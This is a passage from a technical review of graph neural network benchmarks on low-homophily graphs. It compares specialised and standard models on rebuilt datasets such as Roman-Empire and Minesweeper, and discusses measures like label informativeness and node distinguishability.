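| arXiv-year | 169,343 | paper's year | 36.7 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| snap-patents | 2,923,922 | patent's year | 31.3 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| genius | 421,961 | whether an account is marked | 86.7 | 87.4 | 73.6 | 90.8 |
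| twitch-gamers | 168,114 | explicit content | 60.9 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| wiki | 1,925,342 | article's page views | 37.4 | – | 57.1 | 59.8 |

The arXiv-year dataset uses the citation graph from ogbn-arxiv but labels papers by year instead of topic. With topic labels, 65% of edges connect papers in the same class, compared with only 22% with year labels.

LINK, a much older method, is logistic regression on each node's list of links. It learns a weight $W_{kv}$ for every class $k$ and every node $v$ in the graph, and a node's score for a class is the sum of its neighbours' weights:

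$$\text{score}_k(u) = \sum_{v \in N(u)} W_{kv}$$

If most of the labelled people linked to $v$ are women, $v$ has a high weight for that class, and the method is more likely to label other people linked to $v$ as women. It therefore predicts a person's label from the labels of people who share a friend with them. This can work without homophily. In some social networks, people as a whole don't prefer friends of their own gender, but many individuals have friends of mostly one gender, so two friends of the same person are often the same gender.

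LINKX adds the node's features. One MLP processes the links and another the features, and a third combines the results:

$$h_A = \text{MLP}_A(A), \quad h_X = \text{MLP}_X(X), \quad Y = \text{MLP}_f\big(\sigma(W[h_A \| h_X] + h_A + h_X)\big)$$

LINKX has no message passing, so it can train on small random batches of nodes without fetching their neighbours. This made it practical to train on wiki, the largest graph. No graph-based model in the comparison could train on all of wiki's nodes at once with 24 GB of memory, and the wiki scores in the table come from training in batches. H2GCN, which needs every pair of nodes two steps apart, ran out of memory on five of the other six graphs.

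LINKX had the highest score on all seven graphs. On the six where models trained on all nodes at once, it led the next best model by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Its weights are tied to particular nodes, so it can't be applied to a new graph. It could probably also exploit duplicates, because it is very similar to the model that came second on the original Chameleon and Squirrel, a feature-only network that was also given each node's list of links.

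The new datasets didn't replace the old ones. Platonov and colleagues attribute this to the new datasets' size, since many models designed for heterophily can't run on graphs with millions of nodes.

Still, unlike on the university graphs, the GCN beat the MLP on all six graphs where Lim and colleagues tested both, by margins from less than a point on genius to 14 points on snap-patents. SGC with one round of averaging lost to the MLP on all six, and even with the better of one or two rounds it was 2 to 15 points behind the GCN. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, SGC and the GCN had differed by at most one point.

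## Model rankings on rebuilt low-homophily datasets

After finding duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel, Platonov and colleagues built five new low-homophily datasets and used them to compare standard GNNs with heterophily-specific models. The standard GNNs took nearly all the top places. They looked even stronger in later studies, but those studies also suggest that some specialised models did badly in 2023 because of poor settings.

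### Five new datasets

The new datasets had to meet four conditions:

- Homophily is low, as measured by adjusted homophily.
- The edges help, so that GNNs clearly beat a model that ignores them.
- The graphs come from different domains and differ in structure.
- Each graph has roughly 10,000 to 50,000 nodes, which is enough for reliable comparisons but few enough for specialised models that need a lot of memory.

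| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | What to predict | Classes | Metric | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 22,662 | 32,927 | a word's grammatical role | 18 | accuracy | −0.05 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 24,492 | 93,050 | a product's average rating | 5 | accuracy | 0.14 |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 39,402 | whether a cell hides a mine | 2 | ROC AUC | 0.01 |
| Tolokers | 11,758 | 519,000 | whether a worker was banned | 2 | ROC AUC | 0.09 |
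| Questions | 48,921 | 153,540 | whether a user stayed active | 2 | ROC AUC | 0.02 |

Roman-Empire represents the English Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire as a graph with one node per word. An edge joins two words if one directly follows the other or depends on it grammatically. The graph is therefore a long chain with shortcuts, and its two most distant words are 6,824 steps apart.

Amazon-Ratings is a co-purchase graph of books, CDs, DVDs and videos. Its classes are based on product ratings. People who buy two products together may not like them equally, so the graph's homophily is much lower than that of Amazon-Photo, where the classes are product categories.

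Minesweeper is the only synthetic dataset. Its nodes are the cells of a 100 × 100 grid, and each cell is linked to the cells around it. A random 20% of the cells contain mines. A cell's features give the number of mines around it, but this number is unknown for half of the cells.

In Tolokers, the nodes are workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, and an edge means that two workers have worked on the same task. The average worker has 88 neighbours. In Questions, the nodes are users of the website Yandex Q who are interested in medicine, and an edge means that one user answered another's question. Since 97% of these users stayed active, a model could reach 97% accuracy by always predicting "active". ROC AUC avoids this problem because a model that guesses this way scores 50%.

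### The 2023 comparison

Platonov and colleagues trained 17 models on ten random splits of each dataset, using half the nodes for training. Their feature-only baseline was a ResNet, an MLP-like network with skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. The six standard GNNs included a graph transformer (GT) in which each node attends only to its neighbours. GAT-sep and GT-sep are versions of GAT and GT that keep a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours. The last eight rows are the heterophily-specific models.

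| Model | Roman-Empire | Amazon-Ratings | Minesweeper | Tolokers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 65.9 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| GCN | 73.7 | 48.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.7 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| GAT | 80.9 | 49.1 | 92.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| GAT-sep | 88.8 | 52.7 | 93.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| GT | 86.5 | 51.2 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| GT-sep | 87.3 | 52.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
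| H2GCN | 60.1 | 36.5 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| CPGNN | 64.0 | 39.8 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 64.9 | 44.9 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 55.5 |
| FSGNN | 79.9 | 52.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| GloGNN | 59.6 | 36.9 | 51.1 | 73.4 | 65.7 |
| FAGCN | 65.2 | 44.1 | 88.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| GBK-GNN | 74.6 | 46.0 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| JacobiConv | 71.1 | 43.6 | 89.7 | 68.7 | 73.9 |

Standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places across the five datasets, and FSGNN took the other two. If all 17 models had been equally good, the six standard GNNs would have taken about five of those places. Five of the eight specialised models scored lower than the ResNet on Roman-Empire, and six did on Amazon-Ratings. A ResNet given smoothed features, which has no learned message passing, scored 73.9% and 50.7% on these two datasets, slightly above the GCN.

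Some differences in this ranking are too small to mean much. On Tolokers, the top seven models are within 1.4 points of each other, and scores typically varied by about half a point between splits. The gap is much clearer on Roman-Empire, where GAT-sep beat the best specialised model by almost 9 points.

Platonov and colleagues concluded that recent progress on heterophily had been "largely illusionary". The results are good evidence against the belief that low-homophily graphs require specialised models. It is less clear that these models contributed nothing, partly because one idea from them improved the standard GNNs.

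### Separate treatment of the node itself

Keeping a node's own vector separate, the first of H2GCN's three design ideas, improved GAT by 7.9 points on Roman-Empire and 3.6 on Amazon-Ratings. It helped in eight of the ten comparisons (two models on five datasets), but all the differences except those two GAT gains were under 2 points, and those on Tolokers and Questions were under 1.

The effect on Roman-Empire also appears without any trained message passing. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, accuracy was 64.5% with a word's own features, 45.0% with averages over its neighbours, and 76.0% with the word's own features kept side by side with averages over one and two steps. The neighbours' words therefore contain useful information, but a classifier needs input that distinguishes the word being labelled from its neighbours. On Amazon-Ratings, the same combination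 scored 41.8%, slightly less than the two-step average alone (42.9%).

Maji and colleagues tested the change on a GCN. With fastText features, it raised macro F1 by 18 points on Roman-Empire and 4 on Amazon-Ratings. Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN also relied on skip connections, which they call residual connections. These are not enough on their own, since the 2023 GCN had them too but scored 73.7% on Roman-Empire, compared with 91.3% for the tuned version. The tuned model has separate learned weights that ordinary skip connections lack. It also used nine layers, while the 2023 search stopped at five.

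### Different treatment of standard and specialised models

The standard GNNs in the 2023 comparison were considerably stronger than their original versions. Platonov and colleagues added skip connections, layer normalisation and a two-layer MLP after every round of message passing, and reported that these additions were important for good results. They ran the specialised models using the code released with each model, without these additions.

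Platonov and colleagues also tuned the two groups of models differently. For the standard GNNs, they tuned only the number of layers, because the additions had made these models robust to other settings. For each specialised model, they tried four or five values of the learning rate and of weight decay, so these models had at least as many tuning runs. But they kept almost all model-specific settings at the values chosen for the original Squirrel, in which duplicates leak test labels, so some of these settings may have suited copying labels better than learning from a new graph.

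Some of the models appear to have failed to train. In Maji and colleagues' rebuilt version of Amazon-Ratings, which has the same number of nodes as the original, 36.8% of products are in the largest class. In 2023, H2GCN scored 36.5% on Amazon-Ratings and GloGNN scored 36.9%, about what a model would get by putting every product in that class. On Minesweeper, CPGNN and GloGNN scored within about 2 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

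H2GCN already keeps a node's own vector separate, so it is surprising that it did worse than the ResNet on both Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings. When Maji and colleagues tuned it, it beat both the GCN and the MLP on both datasets. Its macro F1 on Amazon-Ratings was 45.7 with fastText features, compared with 44.2 for the GCN and 41.3 for the MLP. Always guessing the largest class would give about 11. They say their ranking of models matches the one from 2023, but H2GCN has clearly moved up. It still trailed GraphSAGE and the versions with separate weights, so a better-tuned H2GCN weakens the 2023 result but does not reverse it.

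### Whether five datasets are enough

The five datasets come from five domains, an improvement on the older six, which came from only three sources. But there is only one graph of each kind, and the models' ranking changes from one graph to the next. The GCN was third on Tolokers and ninth on Roman-Empire. FSGNN was first on Questions but well behind the leaders on Roman-Empire. These results show that specialised designs aren't always necessary, but five graphs are too few to establish how often they help.

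The selection criteria may also favour standard GNNs. They require GNNs to clearly beat a feature-only model, which makes sense for a graph benchmark because otherwise the graph might be useless. But this requirement tends to exclude graphs whose edges make an ordinary GNN less accurate. Many heterophily-specific models are designed to reduce that loss of accuracy, so the comparison gives them little opportunity to show an advantage.

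### Benign, malignant and ambiguous heterophily

Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, argue for the opposite choice of datasets. They consider a graph a real test of a heterophily-specific model only if ordinary message passing does not reliably help. To find such graphs, they compared a two-layer GCN against a two-layer MLP, and SGC with one round of neighbor averaging against a linear classifier, on 27 datasets. In each pair, the second model is the first without the averaging.

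Luan and colleagues first set aside datasets as homophilous if both edge and node homophily were well above 0.5. In the remaining datasets, they classified heterophily as benign if both graph models did better than their counterparts, malignant if both did worse, and ambiguous if one did better and the other worse.

| Group | Number of datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 10 | Texas, Actor, Roman-Empire |
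| Benign | 6 | Amazon-Ratings, arXiv-year, original Squirrel |
| Ambiguous | 5 | pokec, Penn94, filtered Squirrel |
| Homophilous | 6 | Cora, Minesweeper, Tolokers, Questions |

Three of the five rebuilt datasets thus count as homophilous, and Luan and colleagues say that researchers should not use them to test models for heterophily. They are wrong about at least Minesweeper and Questions, because random wiring would give those two datasets almost the same edge homophily.

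The other labels depend on which GCN one uses. In *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024), the GCN did even worse on Roman-Empire than Luan and colleagues' version. These are the accuracies of the GCN and of the feature-only model in four studies:

| Study | GCN | Feature-only model |
|---|---|---|
| *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* | 36.2 | 62.1 |
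| Luan and colleagues | 48.9 | 66.0 |
| Platonov and colleagues | 73.7 | 65.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 91.3 | – |

Roman-Empire is malignant according to the first two rows but would be benign for the GCN in the third. "Malignant" therefore describes how a graph affects a particular simple GCN, and the label may not apply to a different one. A label can also depend on a gap smaller than the typical variation between splits. Amazon-Ratings is benign because the GCN scored 50.1% and the MLP 49.6%.

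### The 2024 re-evaluation

Luan and colleagues tuned the four baselines over three learning rates, five dropout rates and about ten strengths of weight decay. They didn't vary depth, normalisation or skip connections. Tuning significantly improved on the 2023 study's settings in 19 of 28 cases, and raised the GCN's ROC AUC on Questions from 55.2% to 72.7%. Luan and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that the 2023 baselines were robust to their settings. But that claim was about models with skip connections and normalisation, and the models they tuned had neither.

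They then compared 11 specialised models with the best of the four baselines on each dataset. These are average ranks, where lower is better:

| Model | All datasets | Malignant | Benign | Ambiguous | Homophilous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM-GCN | 2.85 | 1.60 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 5.17 |
| FSGNN | 4.39 | 4.56 | 3.17 | 8.00 | 4.17 |
| GloGNN | 5.55 | 6.33 | 5.75 | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| FAGCN | 5.71 | 5.60 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
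| Best baseline | 5.85 | 6.10 | 5.67 | 5.80 | 5.67 |
| H2GCN | 6.92 | 6.50 | 7.33 | 4.50 | 8.00 |

Luan and colleagues name ACM-GCN, FSGNN and GloGNN as the only models with a better overall rank than the best baseline, although FAGCN is also slightly ahead in their table. Only ACM-GCN outranks the best baseline in all four groups. ACM-GCN comes from the same research group, and its score on each dataset is the best among several variants. The best baseline has a similar advantage, because it can be a different model on each dataset. GloGNN's ranks leave out the datasets on which it ran out of memory, and FSGNN's good rank on benign datasets is partly due to the original Chameleon and Squirrel, which have leaked labels.

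The gains also look smaller when compared with stronger baselines. On Roman-Empire, ACM-GCN scored 71.9%, 6 points above the best baseline in this study but 17 points below GAT-sep's 2023 score. On Amazon-Ratings, it scored 52.5%, about a point below GraphSAGE's 2023 score.

For the rebuilt datasets, the re-evaluation offers little independent evidence. The scores of seven specialised models match those from 2023 to the last digit on all five, including the standard deviations, so they are apparently copies. On the filtered versions of Squirrel and Chameleon, however, the scores are new, and some of the changes are large:

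| Model | Squirrel, 2023 | Squirrel, 2024 | Chameleon, 2023 | Chameleon, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2GCN | 35.1 | 42.8 | 26.8 | 42.9 |
| JacobiConv | 29.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| FSGNN | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.6 | 41.0 |
| GCN | 39.5 | 37.3 | 40.9 | 41.5 |

In 2023, H2GCN trailed the GCN by 4 points on Squirrel and 14 on Chameleon, but in 2024 it was ahead on both. Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN is ahead again, with 45.0% on Squirrel and 46.3% on Chameleon. The model that received more effort has ranked higher each time, so the 2023 scores are a poor measure of what H2GCN can do.

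### GRAPHITE

Newer specialised models still claim improvements. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Homophily Booster*, leave the node labels alone and change the graph. Their method, GRAPHITE, adds a node for every feature and links it to every original node that has this feature. Two web pages that contain the same word are then at most two steps apart, however far apart they were before. With $A$ and $X$ again as the original adjacency matrix and the table of features, the new adjacency matrix is

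$$A^* = \begin{pmatrix} A & X \\ X^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Linking similar nodes directly could require almost 2 million edges in a graph of 2,000 nodes. GRAPHITE instead links nodes to feature nodes, adding one edge for each 1 in $X$. Each feature node starts with the average features of the nodes linked to it. A GNN similar to FAGCN then passes messages over the enlarged graph, using learned weights that can be negative.

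The method raises adjusted homophily by 215% to 2,767% on four low-homophily graphs. These percentages are large because the starting values are close to zero. The resulting values, calculated from the published figures, are only about 0.03 to 0.15. They also depend on the labels chosen for the feature nodes, which have no class of their own. Qiu and colleagues gave each feature node a mixture of its neighbours' classes.

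GRAPHITE scored highest among 28 models on all four graphs. The last column shows Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN, which was not part of the comparison.

| Dataset | GCN | Best baseline | GRAPHITE | Tuned GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 30.2 | 36.2 (FAGCN) | 37.7 | – |
| Squirrel, filtered | 35.6 | 40.8 (JKNet) | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Chameleon, filtered | 40.1 | 43.3 (FSGNN) | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| Minesweeper | 72.3 | 91.6 (ChebNet) | 94.8 | 97.9 |

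GRAPHITE leads the best baseline by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues report relative margins of 3.5% to 5.4%, but they calculated the highest, for Chameleon, against a graph transformer and overlooked FSGNN, which did better than the transformer. GRAPHITE's lead over FSGNN is 1.8 points, or about three pages in a test set of 178. On Cora and Citeseer, GRAPHITE was within a point of the best model.

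Qiu and colleagues ran the 27 baselines with the settings their authors had provided and did not tune them for these datasets. GRAPHITE had eight layers, with an MLP and skip connections after each round of message passing, much like the standard GNNs of 2023. The baselines did not get these improvements. FSGNN, which had scored 90.1% on Minesweeper in 2023, scored exactly 50.0% in every split, so it learned nothing.

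The tuned GCN beats GRAPHITE on all three datasets on which both were tested. The splits differ on Squirrel and Chameleon, but both studies used the published splits of Minesweeper, where the GCN leads by 3 points. Minesweeper is the only one of the five rebuilt datasets on which Qiu and colleagues tested GRAPHITE. The method needs features that are either present or absent. The fastText vectors of Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings do not have this form, and Qiu and colleagues leave such features to future work.

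### Testing one change at a time

A fairer test of an idea for low homophily is to add it to an existing model and change nothing else, as in the comparison of GAT with GAT-sep. Qiu and colleagues also did this, running five standard GNNs with and without the feature nodes. All ten scores on Actor and Minesweeper improved, by up to 11 points. GraphSAGE gained the least, 0.1 points on Actor and 0.3 on Minesweeper. It already keeps a node's own vector separate, so the feature nodes may mostly be restoring information that the other models lose by averaging.

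*Heterophily-informed Message Passing* (2025) reports a broader test of this kind, which replaced the usual message passing in four GNNs with a modified form. On ten low-homophily datasets, including all five rebuilt ones, the modified GNNs did about as well as the originals or better in 38 of 40 cases. Because this count includes ties, it suggests that the change rarely hurts performance, but not that it usually helps.

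Other recent papers still rely on old scores. *Beyond Oversquashing* (2026) introduces Schrödinger GNN, which came first on three of the five rebuilt datasets and second on the other two. The paper's baselines include the 2023 scores for the GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GT, with the GCN at 73.7% on Roman-Empire. *S³GNN* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on four of the five datasets, also partly against scores copied from earlier papers. On Roman-Empire, the GCN that Luo and colleagues tuned in 2024 scores more than 17 points higher than the 2023 GCN, so a model can beat the older score by a wide margin and still be behind the tuned GCN.

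## Why a homophily score does not show which graphs are hard

Suppose a graph has two classes and every edge joins nodes of opposite classes. Its edge homophily is zero, but any neighbour's label determines a node's own. For a classifier that can learn this rule, the graph is as easy as a perfectly homophilous one. Homophily measures only how often linked nodes share a class, while a GNN can also use other regular patterns in a node's surroundings.

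### Neighbourhoods that identify a class

Ma and colleagues use such a graph to show that a GCN doesn't need homophily. They give each blue node a single feature with the value 0 and each orange node the value 1. One round of averaging over neighbours changes every blue node's value to 1 and every orange node's to 0. The next round swaps them back, so the two classes stay separate after any number of rounds.

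This version leaves the node itself out of the average. The usual GCN includes it, so with four neighbours a blue node gets 0.8 and an orange node gets 0.2. With only one neighbour, both get 0.5 and the classes can't be told apart.

For the general case, Ma and colleagues look at the mix of classes among a node's neighbours. A GCN can do well if this mix is similar for nodes of the same class and different for nodes of different classes. Homophilous graphs meet this condition because nodes mostly have neighbours of their own class, but many other patterns meet it too.

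Their first theorem covers the similarity within a class. It assumes that a node's features depend only on its class, apart from random variation, and that its neighbours' classes are independent draws from a distribution fixed for that class. All nodes of a class then have the same expected vector after a round of averaging. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the probability that its actual vector $h$ lies at least a distance $t$ from the expected one is limited by

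$$P\left(\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\| \ge t\right) \le 2\,l\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 l}\right)$$

where $l$ is the number of features, $B$ is their largest possible size, and $\rho$ measures how much the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The exponent grows with $d$, so nodes with many neighbours lie close to the centre of their class. But if two classes have the same mix of neighbours, their centres coincide, and additional neighbours don't help.

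The second theorem is about a graph with two classes, in which each same-class pair of nodes has an edge with probability $p$ and each mixed pair with probability $q$. Averaging makes a linear classifier less likely to misclassify a node if

$$d > \left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2$$

With equally large classes, the right-hand side is $1/(2h-1)^2$, where $h$ is the edge homophily. These are the smallest numbers of neighbours that satisfy the condition:

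| Edge homophily | Neighbours needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 26 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 101 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough |

The hardest graphs are in the middle of the homophily scale, not at the bottom. The theorem is somewhat optimistic because it ignores chance variation in how many neighbours belong to each class, which matters most when the features are already good. With the strong features from the earlier averaging example ($\mu = 2\sigma$), averaging at $h = 0.8$ needs twelve neighbours to help, not three.

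### Adding edges to Cora and Citeseer

Ma and colleagues then made real citation graphs less homophilous by adding edges. For Cora, they arranged the seven topics in a ring. To add an edge, they picked a random paper, chose at random one of the two topics next to its own, and linked the paper to a random paper on that topic. Each added edge joins papers on different topics, so it lowers homophily.

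The GCN's accuracy fell at first and then recovered. By the time edge homophily had dropped from 0.81 to 0.25, about 70% of all edges were artificial and the GCN scored 86%, more than on the original graph. The early additions had blurred the original pattern, but the later ones were numerous enough to create a new one. Accuracy approached 100% with still more added edges, and the curve for Citeseer was similar.

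In a second version, they ignored the ring for some of the added edges and chose another topic at random. This changed the pattern without changing homophily. At a homophily of 0.25, accuracy on Cora was lower when the share of random edges was higher. With 40% random edges, accuracy still fell and then recovered as more edges were added, but when nearly all the added edges were random, it only declined. Graphs with the same homophily can therefore be easy or hard for the same GCN.

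The experiment shows that low homophily doesn't prevent a GCN from working, but it gives little evidence of how common helpful patterns are. The procedure uses the true labels of all papers, including the test papers, to place the edges, so each new edge adds information about the labels at both ends. Accuracy close to 100% is therefore expected.

Real graphs with similar homophily can differ in whether a GCN outperforms an MLP. In a 2024 comparison by Luan and colleagues, the GCN trailed the MLP by 13 points on BlogCatalog, which has an edge homophily of 0.40, but led it by 6 on Wiki-cooc, which has 0.34.

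To look for patterns in real graphs, Ma and colleagues compared the class counts among two nodes' neighbours, averaged over all pairs from two given classes:

$$s(c, c') = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_{c'}} \sum_{i \in c,\ j \in c'} \cos\left(d(i), d(j)\right)$$

Here $d(i)$ is the list of how many neighbours of node $i$ belong to each class, $n_c$ is the number of nodes in class $c$, and the cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. Similarity is much higher within classes than between them in Cora, but almost equal in Actor, which fits the GCN's poor results on Actor.

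Similarity was also higher within classes in Chameleon, where Ma and colleagues' tuned GCN scored 68.0% and beat the specialised models they compared it with. But duplicate nodes in the original Chameleon dataset raise both the similarity and the accuracy, so the result is weak evidence for the theory.

### Label informativeness

Platonov and colleagues reduced the idea of informative neighbours to a single number, label informativeness, the share of uncertainty about a node's label that one neighbour's label removes. If $y_\xi$ and $y_\eta$ are the labels at the two ends of a random edge, it is

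$$\text{LI} = \frac{I(y_\xi, y_\eta)}{H(y_\xi)}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. With $c_{ij}$ again as the share of edges from class $i$ to class $j$, and $a_i$ as the share of edge ends in class $i$, the formula becomes

$$\text{LI} = 2 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij} \log c_{ij}}{\sum_i a_i \log a_i}$$

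The value is 1 if a neighbour's label always determines the node's label and 0 if the two labels are independent. Platonov and colleagues proved that it approaches 0 in large, randomly wired graphs as long as no class is too small, so values from different datasets are comparable.

In the example of six papers with three on each subject, six of the seven citations join papers on the same subject. The uncertainty about one paper's subject is 1 bit, and knowing a neighbour's subject reduces it to 0.59 bits, so label informativeness is 0.41. If only one of the seven citations joined papers on the same subject, and each subject still had half of the edge ends, label informativeness would still be 0.41.

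A label informativeness of 0.41 can be enough for accurate predictions, because a model can combine evidence from several neighbours. For example, with two classes of equal size and a homophily of 0.8, label informativeness is only 0.28, but the majority label among five independent neighbours matches the node's own label 94% of the time.

### A random graph with four classes

To separate informativeness from homophily, Platonov and colleagues generated graphs with four classes of equal size. Class 1 is paired with class 4, and class 2 with class 3. On average, a share $p_0$ of a node's neighbours belongs to its own class, $p_1$ to the paired class, and $p_2$ to each of the other two, so $p_0 + p_1 + 2p_2 = 1$.

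Edge homophily is then $p_0$, and random wiring would make a quarter of the edges match, so

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{p_0 - 1/4}{1 - 1/4} = \frac{4}{3}p_0 - \frac{1}{3}$$

Adjusted homophily depends only on $p_0$. Label informativeness depends on all the shares:

$$\text{LI} = 1 + \frac{p_0 \log p_0 + p_1 \log p_1 + 2\,p_2 \log p_2}{\log 4}$$

where a term with a share of 0 counts as 0.

The table shows how far the two measures can diverge.

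| Neighbours | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Adjusted homophily | Label informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all in the node's own class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all in the paired class | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| spread over the three other classes | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| own class or paired class | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| spread over all four classes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

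The second and third rows have the same adjusted homophily, the lowest possible in these graphs. In the second row, a neighbour in class 4 shows that the node belongs to class 1, but in the third row, a neighbour's label only rules out one of the four classes.

Platonov and colleagues gave the nodes word features from the four largest classes of Cora and an average of ten neighbours each. They varied the shares and ran more than 20,000 experiments with each of four GNNs. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and each measure. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graphs have the same order by accuracy as by the measure.

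| Model | Label informativeness | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| GAT | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Graph transformer | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| GCN | 0.76 | 0.19 |

GraphSAGE may follow informativeness most closely because it keeps a node's own vector separate and can rely on it when the neighbours are uninformative.

They also trained the four models on the graphs that Ma and colleagues made from Cora and Citeseer. Accuracy correlated negatively with every homophily measure and positively with label informativeness, with correlations for informativeness of 0.72 to 0.79 on the Cora graphs and 0.51 to 0.80 on the Citeseer graphs. For GraphSAGE on the Citeseer graphs, the correlation was 0.51 with informativeness and −0.54 with adjusted homophily, so informativeness predicted accuracy no better than adjusted homophily did in that case.

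All these graphs contain combinations of homophily and informativeness that real datasets rarely have. These are the values for some real ones:

| Dataset | Classes | Adjusted homophily | Label informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| twitter-hate | 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Actor | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Roman-Empire | 18 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

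Homophily and informativeness mostly agree. Only Roman-Empire clearly combines low homophily with informative neighbours, which makes sense because grammatical roles follow one another in regular ways. The difference in informativeness between ogbn-arxiv and twitter-hate comes largely from their number of classes. If the classes were equal in size and the edges between different classes were spread evenly, their edge homophily of 0.65 and 0.78 would give an informativeness of 0.48 and 0.24, respectively.

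### What single labels leave out

Label informativeness measures how much one neighbour's label reveals about a node's class. It uses each edge separately, which Platonov and colleagues name as a limitation. For example, a graph can consist of four separate triangles, three with two nodes of class A and one of class B, and one with three nodes of class B. Every A node has one neighbour of each class, and every B node has either two A neighbours or two B neighbours, so the labels of both neighbours together always determine a node's class. But half of each class's edge ends lead to A and half to B, so one neighbour's label alone gives no information about the node's class. Label informativeness and adjusted homophily are therefore both 0.

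Labels can also leave out what is in the features. In Minesweeper, the rebuilt dataset of grid cells, the mines are in random places. A mine in one cell says nothing about the next, so label informativeness is 0.00 and adjusted homophily is 0.01. By either measure, the edges should be useless. Platonov and colleagues got these ROC AUC scores in their 2023 comparison:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| ResNet, own features only | 50.9 |
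| ResNet, with the list of each cell's links | 50.4 |
| ResNet, smoothed features | 70.9 |
| GCN | 89.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 93.5 |

A cell's own features can't help predict whether it is a mine because they count only the mines around it, but its neighbours' counts include it. If a cell away from the border shows $k$ mines among its eight neighbours, each neighbour has a $k/8$ chance of being a mine when nothing else is known. A cell next to a 0 is therefore safe, and a cell next to a 5 is more likely than not to be a mine.

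Half of the counts are hidden, so a cell has about four visible ones around it. A GNN can combine these, and with several layers it can also use counts further away. For example, if a cell's count is one and that mine can be located from other counts, the cell's remaining neighbours are safe. This may be why the GNNs score much higher than a ResNet with smoothed features.

In Ma and colleagues' theorems and the four-class graphs, a node's features depend only on its own class. A single neighbour's features therefore give information about the node only through the neighbour's class, and give none if the two nodes' classes are independent. This reasoning doesn't apply to Minesweeper, where a cell's features depend on the classes of the cells around it.

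Minesweeper is artificial, but label informativeness is also at most 0.04 in Amazon-Ratings, Tolokers and Questions, where the best GNN beats the ResNet by about 8 to 11 points. Platonov and colleagues do not claim that label informativeness always predicts GNN performance.

### Node distinguishability

In 2023, Luan and colleagues proposed comparing the nodes' vectors directly. Node distinguishability is how well these vectors separate the classes, so it takes the features into account. One way to express it is the ratio used by Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024), in *What Is Missing In Homophily?*:

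$$J = \frac{\text{average squared distance between nodes of the same class}}{\text{average squared distance between nodes of different classes}}$$

A lower ratio is better. If the ratio is lower when computed from averages over each node's neighbours than from the nodes' own features, the edges should help classify the nodes.

Luan and colleagues also criticised Ma and colleagues for considering only distances within a class. Luan and colleagues give an example in which two blue nodes and a green node each have one orange, one yellow and one green neighbour. Averaging over neighbours keeps the blue nodes together but also makes the green node look the same as them. This is a fair criticism of Ma and colleagues' first theorem, but their full condition already requires the classes to have different neighbours.

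To see how averaging changes distinguishability, Luan and colleagues used a model with two classes whose $F$ features are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$. They measured the separation with a form of Jeffreys divergence:

$$D = \frac{d^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right) + \frac{F}{4}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\rho^2} - 2\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

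The first term grows with the distance $d$ between the class centres and shrinks with the spread around them. The second is positive if one class is more spread out than the other, which also helps to tell them apart. (Luan and colleagues put a minus sign in front of $D$, so in their plots lower is better.)

Averaging over $k$ neighbours multiplies the distance between the two class centres by $|2h-1|$. It also mixes the variances of the two classes and divides the results by $k$. The table applies the formula to the paper's standard example, which has two features, variances of 1 and 2, and five neighbours per node. The last column is for the difference between a node's features and its neighbours' average, which some models designed for heterophily use.

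| Homophily | Own features | Neighbour average | Difference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
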